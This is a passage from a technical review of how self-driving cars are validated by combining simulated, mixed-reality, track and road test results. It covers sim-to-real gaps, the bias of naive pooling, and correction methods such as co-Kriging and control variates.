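Simulation was misleading in every setting where either the real or the simulated car failed. The overall failure rates were fairly similar, with the real car failing 7 of 29 runs (24%) and the simulated car 5 of 29 (17%). But all five simulated failures were on a course that the real car completed every time, and all seven real failures were in two settings where the simulated car never failed.

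Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in all six settings, but with so few runs this is weaker evidence than it appears. If the modular system fails half the time on the hard course, eight runs could easily produce two failures or six. The difference between the two failures with simulated sensors and the four in real driving could also be chance. DAVE-2's difference on the hard course, five failures against none, is much harder to explain by chance.

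The path gaps are also hard to interpret. If one car leaves the road halfway round and the other finishes the lap, their paths end in different places, which probably accounts for much of the largest gaps. The study does not report the path gap between two real runs, so it is hard to say whether the 0.84 metres for mixed reality on the hard course reflects an error or just the normal variation of a car that failed half its runs.

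### Which gap each route narrowed

To measure errors in the simulated car's motion, the researchers sent identical commands to the real and simulated cars. With the same throttle, the real car travelled 2.87 metres and the simulated one went 0.87 metres further. The simulated car also turned too tightly. On left turns, where the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres, the simulated car's was 0.81 metres too small. On right turns the error was only 0.16 metres. The researchers suspect that the simulator's car model had been tuned on right turns.

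Putting the real car in the loop almost eliminated these errors, as expected when the same car is driving. Braking distance was an exception. The simulated car stopped about 2 centimetres too early, while the real car in the vehicle-in-the-loop test stopped about 5 centimetres too late, compared with 18 centimetres in ordinary driving.

On the hard course, DAVE-2 failed all five runs with simulated sensors whether the car was real or virtual, so more accurate motion didn't correct the result. The network was trained on real images, and the simulated ones looked too different. On a scale where identical images score 1, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93. A high score is expected for mixed-reality images because most of each one is the real camera picture, but using them also changed DAVE-2's result on the course.

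In the new room, the simulation instead overestimated how well the car would drive. The real camera picked up unfamiliar surroundings, and the network steered the car off the road in every run, on average 37% of the way round. The simulated car finished every lap because the simulated room lacked the details that caused the network to fail.

The researchers then repeated the hard course with the modular system, replacing its perception with the exact position of each obstacle. The real car, which had failed four of eight runs with its own sensors, completed all eight. The gap between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. This is direct evidence that a car can pass every test when it is given the obstacles' positions and still fail half the time when it has to find them itself.

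Mixed reality had its own errors, because virtual obstacles did not always appear exactly where real ones would have. The researchers drew a box around each obstacle in the real and mixed-reality images and measured how much the boxes overlapped. For a pair of obstacles, the overlap fell from 75% at 40 centimetres to 29% at 160. In the lidar data, the position error for a single obstacle grew from 3 centimetres to 12 over the same range.

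### From an indoor car to a full-size one

Small cars are popular for this research because a crash costs little and injures nobody. *MMRHP* (2025), which describes another miniature mixed-reality platform, presents the problem as a trade-off between physical realism, the number of tests and cost. A miniature car is a compromise that loses some realism, including much of the physics that matters in a high-speed crash.

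Lambertenghi and colleagues found that perception errors mattered more than errors in the car's motion, but this may not hold at motorway speed, where braking can decide the result. Their small car drove at less than a metre per second and received a new command about every 50 milliseconds. In that time, a car travels 3 centimetres at 0.6 m/s and 1.5 metres at 30 m/s, the speed in the wet-road cut-in. The small car also has no suspension or weight transfer comparable to a full-size car's, and the tests included no wet roads.

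Other conditions may have made the gap look larger or smaller than it would be for a commercial car. The simulator was not fully photorealistic, which probably made the camera network perform worse. But the driving software ran on the same desktop computer for all four routes, so the study couldn't reveal failures caused by a slower computer in the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems, though different in magnitude, with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but say they did not assess whether the results transfer to real vehicles. In their 2026 mapping study, they likewise warn that physical tests with scaled cars are not enough to establish such transfer.

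The small-car study is better evidence that certain errors can happen than of how often they happen. It shows that simulated and real tests can have similar overall failure rates even when the car fails in completely different places, whatever the car's size. But its finding that no simulated failure recurred in reality does not hold generally, since more than half of the runs were unsafe when Fremont and colleagues tested predicted failures on a track.

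The type of fault may explain part of this difference. Most of the unsafe runs with the full-size car involved poor planning, which a simulator can reproduce even if its sensor data are rough. The small car's real-world failures came mainly from perception, where the simulated data were weakest. One study had six unsafe runs and the other had seven, which is too few to confirm this explanation.

### Other paired tests

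Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella had already compared lane-keeping systems on virtual and physical tracks, also with a small car, in *Mind the Gap!* (2021). They described the usual industrial sequence as simulation, then private tracks, then public roads. They found a gap between the virtual and physical results, and the two intermediate routes in the 2025 experiment were added to show where that gap comes from.

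More recent work shows that some measurements carry over between routes better than others. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tested software that performs manoeuvres such as the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins around to face the other way. A failed attempt can roll the car over, so the researchers used simulation to find less risky settings for real tests, then compared the real and simulated runs under matched conditions.

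The real car reached 5.6 m/s and the simulated one 12.8 m/s. A car's turning rate on a given curve is proportional to its speed, so the simulated car would turn about 2.3 times as fast even if the simulator were perfect. Measures of turning rate therefore carried over only after the researchers divided them by speed, while measures of the path's shape carried over directly. By comparing the simulated and real data, the researchers also found a defect that they had not seen in either alone.

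Public-road drives can be used for matched tests if the real run comes first. *Sim2Val* (2025) used events such as intersections, bends and stops from road tests of a driving system. For each event, the simulator replayed two seconds of the recording, then let the software drive for eight seconds in closed loop. The study compared the real and simulated runs on how well the car kept to the centre of its lane and how far it was from the nearest road user at the end.

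The simulated and real measurements were highly correlated, which is encouraging because the data came from a real vehicle on real roads. But a simulator that always leaves two metres too much space can correlate perfectly with reality and still show no near misses. Starting each simulation from the recorded state also removes some of the errors that affected Fremont and colleagues' results, and the two runs have only eight seconds to diverge. A match in these events is weak evidence of how the car would handle a hard cut-in.

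Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, argues for the same order on a larger scale. It proposes building a detailed virtual copy of each real test, including the weather, the lighting and the behaviour of everyone on the road, so that the real and simulated runs are identical. Developers would then not have to reproduce a simulated scenario with dummies and hand-operated triggers. But ordinary drives contain few failures, so developers would still have to stage dangerous cases on a track.

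Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give an example of formal reasoning about how well simulated and real outcomes match, which they call a first step towards statistically sound safety claims. The formula for a fleet without crashes roughly estimates how many matched runs such a claim might need. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of simulated passes are unsafe in reality, a team would have to repeat about 300 randomly chosen simulated passes on a track, and every track run would have to be safe. At Fremont and colleagues' pace of about 25 runs a day, this would take eight people 12 days and cover one car turning right at one intersection.

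## What goes wrong when results from different routes are simply added together

Physical tests are slow, so a developer usually has thousands of simulated runs and far fewer real ones. The simplest way to use both is to divide the total number of crashes by the total number of runs. This is naive pooling, and Huang and colleagues rejected it in 2018 because the routes are not equally credible.

### A worked example

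Suppose the car's true probability of crashing in a cut-in is 0.002, or one in 500. The simulator leaves out a delay in the brakes, so the simulated car crashes only half as often, with a probability of 0.001. The team runs 10,000 simulated cut-ins and 200 physical ones, with the same realistic mix of speeds and gaps in both. On average it will see 10 simulated crashes and 0.4 physical ones, so the pooled estimate is

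(10 + 0.4) / (10,000 + 200) ≈ 0.00102

The usual 95% interval for an estimate p from n runs is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). Here it runs from about 0.0004 to 0.0016, which excludes the true value, 0.002. The number of crashes varies by chance from batch to batch, but only about 17% of batches would give an interval that includes the true value, when 95% should.

Further simulation makes the interval narrower without moving it towards the truth:

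| Simulated runs | Physical runs | Expected pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.00102 | 0.00040 to 0.00164 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.00100 | 0.00081 to 0.00120 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.00100 | 0.00094 to 0.00106 |

If the team has n_s simulated runs and n_r physical ones, and the crash probabilities are p_s in the simulator and p_r in reality, the error that remains on average is

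pooled bias = n_s / (n_s + n_r) × (p_s − p_r)

The bias of the pooled estimate is the simulated share of the runs times the simulator's bias. In the example, that is 0.98 × (−0.001), or about −0.00098. Every extra simulated run brings the share closer to 1.

A team still has reasons to pool the results. The 200 physical runs have a 67% chance of producing no crash, in which case they show only that the crash probability is probably below 1.5%. The pooled estimate is also closer to the truth on average, with a typical error of about 0.001 compared with 0.003 for the physical runs alone, although by 3,000 physical runs the physical result alone would be closer. The greater danger is the interval around the pooled estimate, which makes the team confident that the car is safer than it is.

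### When pooling does no harm

Pooling is harmless if the simulator has the same crash probability as the road, or if simulated runs are a tiny share of the total. It also does little harm when the bias is small compared with the random error. If the simulator's crash probability were 0.0019, pooling 10,000 simulated runs would produce a bias of about 0.0001, a quarter of the random error. With a million runs, the same bias would be more than twice the random error, and the interval would usually miss the true crash probability.

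A team can also safely pool results from a simulator that exaggerates danger if the team only wants to show that the crash probability is below some limit. With a simulated probability of 0.003, the team would overestimate the risk and might delay a car that was good enough.

It is hard to know which case applies. Two hundred physical runs without a crash are unsurprising whether the true crash probability per run is 0.001 or 0.002, and would happen 13% of the time even if it were 0.01. A team that finds no significant difference between its simulated and physical results may have too few physical runs to detect one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with robot arms, using paired real and simulated trials to correct the bias. The corrected intervals stopped shrinking after a certain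 number of simulations, as they should when there are few real trials.

### Unrealistic frequencies

Pooling results can mislead even when every simulated run is accurate. Suppose one in ten cut-ins on real roads is hard, and the car crashes in 1.1% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the easy ones. The overall crash probability per cut-in is 0.1 × 0.011 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.002. If half the simulated cut-ins are hard, the pooled estimate is 0.006, three times the true value. If one in a hundred is hard, the estimate is 0.0011, which is too low. Importance weights can correct this when the tester knows how often hard and easy cut-ins occur on real roads.

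*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation* treats such distortion as a general weakness of existing simulated safety tests, next to unrealistic behaviour and unrealistic motion.

 The tool that this 2026 paper introduces, CrashSim, uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated traffic.

Road results can have the same problem. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared road tests of the same software version from different weeks and regions. The researchers trained a program to guess which of two datasets a scenario came from. It was right 53% of the time for different weeks in one region, barely better than chance, but 66.5% of the time for different regions. Even from week to week, they found more U-turns on the test routes, more large vehicles cutting in and temporary changes to the road.

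The expected squared error of an uncorrected estimate is Δ² + σ²/n, where Δ is the bias from the wrong mix of scenarios, σ² is the variance of a single result and n is the number of runs. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. In an artificial dataset with a true rate of 0.4097, the uncorrected estimate was 0.3466, and reweighting brought it to 0.3915.

### One model error in every run

The formula for the 95% interval assumes that the runs are independent, but all runs in one simulator share its errors. If the simulated brakes respond too quickly, they do so in all 10,000 cut-ins.

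Suppose simulators of a certain quality typically get the crash probability wrong by 0.0005, some too high and some too low. A million runs in one of them would then estimate that probability only about as accurately as 8,000 independent road runs, whose random error is the same size. Running a second simulator can reveal some shared errors and adds little time. Sorokin and colleagues spent about 1,395 hours searching for lane-keeping failures, then a little over 25 more hours checking over 6,000 of them across simulators.

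Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also show that if an assessor has any doubt that the tests are independent, a growing record without failures can eventually lower confidence in the system. The tests may be too easy, or the program that judges them may be missing failures.

A simplified example shows how this happens. Before testing, an assessor thinks there is a 75% chance that the car is good, crashing once in 10,000 runs. There is a 20% chance that it is bad, crashing once in 500, and a 5% chance that it is bad and the checking program never reports a crash. After 2,000 runs without a reported crash, the assessor should be 92% confident that the car is good. That confidence should fall to 85% after 10,000 runs and 43% after 30,000. Even a good car should have crashed about three times by then, so a broken checking program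 is now the more likely explanation.

When Salako and Zhao modelled deaths per mile for a self-driving fleet, they found that a few failures followed by a very long run of successes could support more confidence than no failures at all, because the failures ruled out the possibility that the successes were meaningless. Assuming that tests are statistically independent isn't always harmful, but Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that it can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

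### Old software

Suppose an update makes the car slower to react to cut-ins and raises its crash probability from 0.001 to 0.002. If the team pools 9,000 runs from the old version with 1,000 from the new one, the estimate will be about 0.0011. The bias formula applies here too, with the old version in place of the simulator. Huang and colleagues call it illegitimate to directly use results from before an update, but they think old results can be useful once a model links them to the current software.

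This affects road records too, since a fleet that drives for years gets many updates. The podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) criticizes safety studies for often ignoring such changes. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, also objects to companies that dismiss past failures as fixed, mostly without public evidence of the fix. A company that leaves out old crashes for this reason but still counts the old miles will report a lower crash rate than any version of its software achieved.

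### Failures that mean different things

Zhao and colleagues note that "failure" can mean a crash, a death, a near miss or a human taking over the controls. If a team records 10 crashes in 10,000 simulated runs and 3 near misses in 200 physical ones, adding them to get 13 failures in 10,200 runs gives neither a crash rate nor a near-miss rate.

Differences in counting rules can be harder to see. The results of Liu and colleagues' simulated driving test leave out runs in which the car gets stuck. That is reasonable for a crash rate, but a track team might well count a stuck car as a failure.

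Categories that companies define themselves are even harder to combine. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim that depends on what Tesla considers notable. Even if everyone agreed on the term, 380,000 miles without a notable incident would show with 95% confidence only that such incidents happen less often than about once every 127,000 miles.

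A single mileage total may combine different kinds of driving. In December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari could not tell whether this included supervised driving or testing before the paid service began. A human ready to intervene prevents some crashes, so supervised miles can't simply be counted in the same crash rate as driverless ones.

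### Reused tests

Suppose a car fails 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, and engineers change the software until it passes all 1,000. Because they chose the changes to pass these scenarios, the result is weaker evidence than passing 1,000 new ones, which would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.3%. If the changes fixed only half of the underlying problems, the car would still fail about 1% of new scenarios.

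If a version fails 1% of scenarios, a fresh set of 300 has a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. The team then has to avoid retesting until it gets a clean result. If it tests ten versions that all fail 1% of scenarios, each on its own fresh set of 300, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass every test.

Salako and Zhao describe a stricter practice for the protection systems of nuclear reactors. After a failure, engineers take the system offline, fix it and resume testing with a new sequence of demands. Developers of self-driving cars can still use old scenarios to check that a fault hasn't returned, as long as they leave those passes out when they calculate the failure rate.

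### When to stop testing, and what risk remains

Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper on the statistical foundation of scenario-based testing asks when a team can stop, what risk remains at that point, whether chosen scenarios improve safety more than ordinary driving does, and how a simulator's fidelity affects the answer. Developers often stop when they have covered a planned set of scenarios. A team that runs all 2,560 combinations in Huang and colleagues' cut-in grid has covered the whole grid, but it still doesn't know the crash rate. For that it needs

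θ = Σ θᵢ × Opᵢ

where θᵢ is the probability of failure in scenario type i, Opᵢ is how often that type occurs in real driving, and θ is the overall probability of failure. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept, including the uncertainty that the simulator adds.

The difference between a simulated and a real estimate comes from random error in the simulation, random error on the road and the simulator's bias. More runs reduce the random errors, but only a better simulator reduces the bias. One proposal is to accept a simulator if its estimate is within a chosen distance of the road estimate at a chosen confidence level.

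In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The team wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data support only 83% confidence. With 4,000 simulated scenarios and 102 near misses (2.55%), confidence rises to 91%, mostly because the simulated rate is higher. Had the rate stayed at 2.25%, confidence would have reached only 84%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. The simulator meets the 95% requirement after the team improves it and gets 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios.

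The team then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. Zhao and colleagues correctly present this as an interval for the simulator's rate, but a reader could easily mistake it for an interval for the car's rate on the road. The road estimate of 3.4% lies outside the interval, and the test allowed the simulator and road rates to differ by two percentage points.

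The method also works poorly for rare events, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. In the cut-in example, 200 physical runs would probably contain no crash, so the estimate from those runs would be zero, compared with 0.001 from the simulator. These estimates are so close that a simulator that misses half of all crashes could easily qualify. The researchers therefore want separate evidence that the simulator's physics is sound, and further checks once the cars are in service.

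### Ten billion simulated miles

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, who won the 2007 Turing Award, objects to using simulated mileage as proof of safety. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Xiao (2026) asked him about an unnamed American company that claims 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. Sifakis called the claim technically meaningless and said that simulated miles have to be tied to real ones, and that a company must state the weather, the road conditions and the car's configuration. He has an interest in the subject, as chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans a fleet of 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. His advice allows for simulation, which CaoCao plans to check against tests with real cars.

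The figures support him, since at the American rate of reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 19,000 crashes in 10 billion miles. Good driving alone probably doesn't explain having none, because many crashes are other drivers' fault. More likely, the simulated traffic was too easy or the count left crashes out. Pooling would hide this problem because simulated miles would far outnumber real ones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives one of the largest real totals available, but adding 10 billion simulated miles to 200 million real ones would make the total 98% simulation, as in the cut-in example.

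Sifakis's deeper objection is that nobody has a coverage criterion for self-driving cars, meaning a way to show that the tests include every dangerous situation. He counts about 15 driving manoeuvres, which engineers can check one at a time. Combinations are much harder to check, because there are more than 750,000 possible sequences of just five manoeuvres. He concludes that there is no scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe.

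A large enough sample of real driving can show that a fleet has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, even if nobody has listed all the hazards. Covering all the hazards wouldn't settle whether the fleet is safe, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, coverage doesn't show how much risk remains.

The usual reply to Sifakis is that developers simulate miles to find faults, not to estimate a crash rate. Zhao and colleagues likewise distinguish debug testing, which looks for defects, from acceptance testing, which measures whether a product is good enough. Suppose a fault causes a failure in one ordinary scenario out of 500. A hundred random scenarios would miss it 82% of the time. If a search algorithm can raise the chance of failure to one in 20 per test, a hundred tests would miss it only 0.6% of the time. For this purpose, the simulator only has to be accurate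 enough to produce faults that engineers can confirm on a real car, even if its frequencies are unrealistic.

This argument supports using simulation but does little to support the ten-billion-mile claim. A company looking for faults should report how many it found and fixed, and billions of miles without an accident would be a disappointing result by that measure.

Testing chosen scenarios also does not always find faults faster than ordinary driving. Suppose the same fault appears only in cut-ins, which make up a tenth of real scenarios, and causes a failure in 2% of them. If 1,000 tests are divided equally among 100 types of scenario, only ten will be cut-ins, and the chance of finding the fault is 18%. With 1,000 random scenarios, the chance is 86%. A search may also find faults that hardly matter. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults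 would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

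## Statistical methods for combining results of unequal credibility

Simply pooling simulated and physical results is a mistake because it treats the simulator's error as zero. A team can instead run some scenarios both in the simulator and with the real car, then use the difference between the results to correct those from scenarios run only in the simulator. Co-Kriging makes this correction separately for each combination of speeds and distances. Other methods correct only an overall average or count each simulated run as a fraction of a physical one.

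### Kriging: a curve with its uncertainty

Kriging fits a curve through test results and calculates how uncertain the curve is at every point. Its name comes from Krige, who worked on evaluating ore deposits. In Huang and colleagues' cut-in, a test point x is a combination of speed, gap and closing speed, and the result is the smallest gap between the cars. The method assumes that similar cut-ins have similar results. For an untested cut-in x, it gives

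estimate(x) = β + r(x)ᵀ R⁻¹ (Y − β)

variance(x) = τ² × (1 − r(x)ᵀ R⁻¹ r(x))

Y is the list of results so far, β is their average and τ² is the variance before any testing. R contains the correlations between the tested cut-ins, and r(x) contains the correlations between x and each tested cut-in. The correlation is 1 for identical cut-ins and falls towards 0 as their settings differ more. The superscripts T and −1 denote the matrix transpose and inverse.

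With a single test result y₁, the estimate reduces to β + r(y₁ − β) and the variance to τ²(1 − r²). Suppose the model starts from an average smallest gap β of 4 metres with a standard deviation τ of 2 metres, and one test at a closing speed of 10 m/s gives a smallest gap of 1.7 metres. If the correlation r with a cut-in at 11 m/s is 0.9, the estimated gap at 11 m/s is 1.9 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.9 metres. If the correlation with a cut-in at 16 m/s is only 0.3, the estimate is 3.3 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.9 metres.

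A faster closing speed should leave less room, but the estimate at 16 m/s is higher because the curve returns toward the average where there are no tests nearby. Only the wide uncertainty shows that little test data supports the estimate for that cut-in.

To get a crash probability, Huang and colleagues calculate the chance that the smallest gap is zero or less at each x. In this example, that chance is about 1% at 11 m/s and 4% at 16 m/s. They then average these chances, weighting each by how often that cut-in occurs in traffic.

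### Co-Kriging, layer by layer

Co-Kriging starts with a curve through the least trusted results and adds a correction for each more trusted source. In Huang and colleagues' ranking there are four layers: old data, simulation, AR track tests and road tests. If h_t(x) is the result from layer t, the model fits an ordinary Kriging curve d₁(x) to the old data. For each higher layer it fits a curve d_t(x) to the differences h_t(x) − h_{t−1}(x), at the points where the team has tested both. The prediction for the road is the sum

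y₄(x) = d₁(x) + d₂(x) + d₃(x) + d₄(x)

The variances add up as well. With invented numbers for one cut-in, the calculation looks like this:

| Layer | Correction | Estimated smallest gap | Standard deviation of this layer | Standard deviation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | – | 2.4 m | 0.3 m | 0.30 m |
| Simulation | −0.7 m | 1.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.36 m |
| AR track | −0.9 m | 0.8 m | 0.3 m | 0.47 m |
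| Road | −0.2 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.76 m |

In the simulation layer, a crash looks almost impossible. After the track and road corrections, its estimated chance rises to about 22%, partly because the estimated gap is smaller and partly because the road correction is based on few tests.

### Which test to run next

The model can also help a team spend its budget. For each possible test, it calculates how much the result is likely to change the estimated crash probability p̂. Huang and colleagues define the information gained from testing cut-in x on layer t as the expected squared change,

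IG(x, t) = E[(p̂ before the test − p̂ after it)²]

and choose the test with the highest IG(x, t) / C(x, t), where C is its cost.

Suppose a simulated run costs 1 unit and would typically shift the estimate by 0.0001, while a track run costs 400 units and would shift it by 0.003. The track run's shift is 30 times as large, so its information gain, which grows with the square of the shift, is 900 times as large. The track run therefore yields 2.25 times as much information per unit of cost. Because the cost can depend on the scenario, a team can also assign a higher cost to dangerous tests.

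The rule depends on the model's estimate of its uncertainty. If the model underestimates the simulator's error, the rule will undervalue the physical tests that would reveal that error. Huang and colleagues fixed the test points in advance in both of their experiments instead of using the rule.

### What the two experiments tested

The first experiment used three mathematical curves in place of test results. The "real" curve was exp(−(x/2)²), a bell shape with a peak of 1. A good approximation, exp(−(x/3)²) − 0.1, and a rough one, 0.7 − (x/6)², represented cheaper tests. The researchers took 4 points from the real curve, 7 from the good approximation and 21 from the rough one, all with x between −5 and 5.

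Kriging with the four real points alone had a mean squared error of 0.0572. Adding the good approximation reduced it to 0.0093, and then adding the rough one reduced it to 0.0087. Most of the benefit came from the good approximation's seven fairly accurate results. The 21 rough results helped mainly at the right-hand edge, where the other sources had no tests. With only the four real points, the 95% interval missed the real curve over most of its peak, from −1 to 3. A Kriging model's intervals can be too narrow when there are too few tests to estimate how quickly the results vary.

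The second experiment used the cut-in grid of 2,560 combinations. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 results at random and kept exact values for 500 of them as the trusted data. To make the less trusted data, they added random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to all 1,000. On the remaining 1,560 combinations, Kriging with the trusted data alone had a mean squared error of 3.3948, and co-Kriging with both sets had 2.3836. The typical error fell from about 1.8 metres to 1.5, which is still nearly as large as the 1.7-metre margin in the wet-road example.

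This is weak evidence that co-Kriging can correct a simulator. The noise averaged zero, so the noisy data contained no systematic error to correct. Its standard deviation was only 0.29 metres, so the model in effect received 500 extra results that were almost exact. Ordinary Kriging that treated all 1,000 noisy results as real might have done about as well, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. It also reports no estimated crash probabilities for the cut-in, and the experiment included no track or road tests.

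### Where the assumptions fail

Huang and colleagues treat the layers as independent, which implies that a simulated result contains no information about the simulator's error. But if the simulator leaves out a brake delay, the error grows with the closing speed. Fast-closing cut-ins also have the smallest simulated gaps, so a small simulated gap is a sign of a large error.

Their model also passes exactly through every trusted result, as if repeating a test would always give the same answer. A real car's behavior varies between runs, as the track runs with the hesitant pedestrian showed. Engineers can account for this variation by adding a noise term to the correlations in R, but they then need repeated physical tests to estimate the noise.

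The third difficulty is that the model assumes every trusted test uses a combination of settings, such as speed and gap, that the team has already tested on all the cheaper layers. On a public road, other drivers determine those settings. The team can get matching results by recreating each road event in the simulator afterwards, as *Sim2Val* did, but it can't choose which events it gets.

Kriging also has to model how the car responds to every input, which gets harder when scenarios have more variables than the three in the cut-in. Sorokin and colleagues' method predicts only whether two simulators will agree, which is easier. It found 1.6 times as many failures in the detailed simulator as a method that used a learned model to predict test outcomes.

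### Co-Kriging on a real car

A version of co-Kriging has guided physical tests of a full-size car, although the aim was to tune its steering rather than measure its safety. Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, adjusted six steering settings on a Volkswagen Golf that drove itself around an oval track. Their model multiplies the lower layer by a scaling factor before adding the correction:

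y_t(x) = ρ × y_{t−1}(x) + d_t(x)

If a simulator always doubles the true gap, multiplying its output by ρ = 0.5 removes the error. Huang and colleagues' model fixes ρ at 1, so it would have to learn a different correction for every cut-in.

The team simulated laps first, then ran 17 tests with the car. They scored each lap on how far the car strayed from its path and how smoothly it steered; lower scores were better. The best settings scored 0.258, compared with 0.282 for the best settings from simulation and 0.351 for settings that engineers had tuned by hand.

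The first lap was the best, but the model had no track results at that point, so combining the two sources could not have contributed to the success. None of the next 16 runs improved on it, and the car failed to complete the lap in five of them. Separate simulation-only trials support the method better. In those, the search found good settings faster with data from an imperfect simulator than without it, though the search slowed as the simulator's tyre model became less accurate.

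### Correcting an average with matched runs

Often a team needs only an average, such as the share of cut-ins that end in a near miss. Control variates, a long-established statistical technique, can correct the average without modelling every combination of settings. The team needs n matched runs, each with a physical result F and a simulated result G for the same scenario, plus k further simulated runs G′. The estimate is

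μ̂ = mean(F) + β × (mean(G′) − mean(G))

If the extra simulated runs went worse than the matched ones, the matched scenarios were probably easier than average, and the formula adjusts the physical result accordingly. The best value of β is k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G), which gives a variance of

Var(μ̂) = (Var(F) / n) × (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the physical and simulated results, not the scaling factor in co-Kriging. Even unlimited simulation reduces the variance by at most a fraction ρ². Simulation can therefore reduce the number of physical tests needed by up to 81% when the correlation is 0.9, and by up to 25% when it is 0.5.

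Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed for combining a few measured values with many computer predictions, works in a similar way. In its simplest form it sets β to 1, so the estimate becomes

μ̂ = mean(G′) + mean(F − G)

Badithela and colleagues call the second term the "rectifier". It is the simulator's average error, measured on the matched runs.

Suppose a team runs 200 cut-ins both ways. The real car has 20 near misses and the simulated car has 12, ten of them in the same cut-ins. In 10,000 further simulations there are 700 near misses. The simulator's rate is 7%, but on the matched runs it was four percentage points too low, so the prediction-powered estimate is 11%:

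| Method | Estimated near-miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Physical runs alone | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| Naive pooling | 7.1% | 6.6% to 7.6% |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 11.0% | 7.6% to 14.4% |
| Control variates | 10.8% | 7.5% to 14.1% |

The correlation between simulated and physical results here is 0.62, so with control variates the 200 matched runs give about as precise an estimate as 320 physical runs alone. A million more simulations would barely narrow the interval, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 physical results.

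Badithela and colleagues warn that control-variate intervals can be too narrow when there are few matched runs, because the method estimates its own variance from those runs. In their tests, these intervals missed the true value more often as the number of simulations grew. They designed their own intervals to stay valid for small samples, but these are wider.

A team can also check whether the simulator is worth using. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes a method that resamples the matched runs many times to see how well they support the correction. If the resulting interval for β includes zero, the method ignores the simulator for that round of training. The real-robot tests had only four matched runs per round, which can be too few for a reliable check.

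### How many physical tests these methods saved

Exact matches aren't always possible, for instance when the physical results come from an earlier software version. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on data from any source to predict a test's result from a description of the scenario. It then corrects the network's average error using results from the system and conditions being assessed. The method can use biased training data because the correction uses separate results.

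The savings below are for estimating an average with the same precision. For Luo and colleagues, they are the reduction in variance, which is roughly the share of tests saved:

| Source | What the researchers tested | Correlation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sim2Val* | Car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 0.995 | 138 matched runs instead of 807 physical ones |
| *Sim2Val* | Four-legged robot, speed errors | 0.07 | None |
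| Badithela and colleagues | Robot arm trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Badithela and colleagues | Robot arm with a more general system | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Badithela and colleagues | The same arm, easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |
| Luo and colleagues | Driving software from the US, assessed on German data | Not given | 15% to 20% |
| Luo and colleagues | New version of driving software, using data on five older ones | 0.83 | 38% |

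The saving of 669 runs at intersections is the only one in the table from physical tests of a self-driving car. In Luo and colleagues' German test, the software only planned paths for recorded scenes, and their test of a new version used a closed-loop simulation in place of road driving. The intersection saving comes from favourable conditions, because the simulator rebuilt scenes recorded on the real drives. The intersection result is also an average distance of about 10 metres, which gives little information about how often the car comes within one metre.

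Matched runs on a track may produce a much lower correlation. In Fremont and colleagues' 23 runs with the hesitant pedestrian, the correlation between the simulated and real closest distances was about 0.5. At that level, control variates could reduce the number of physical runs needed by only about a quarter. The estimate is rough because the sample is small and the researchers deliberately chose dangerous, marginal and safe cases.

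Training a correction can take almost as many tests as it saves. For the four-legged robot, *Sim2Val* used 50 of its 200 matched runs to train a program that predicted the real result from the simulated one. This raised the correlation to 0.62 and reduced the number of runs needed for the estimate to 145. With the 50 training runs included, the total was 195, only five fewer than the original 200.

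### Discounting simulated runs

A Bayesian analysis starts with a belief about the failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with test results. One way to include simulation is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the simulated data (how probable those data are at a given failure rate θ) to a power a between 0 and 1:

posterior(θ) ∝ L(θ; physical data) × L(θ; simulated data)^a × prior(θ)

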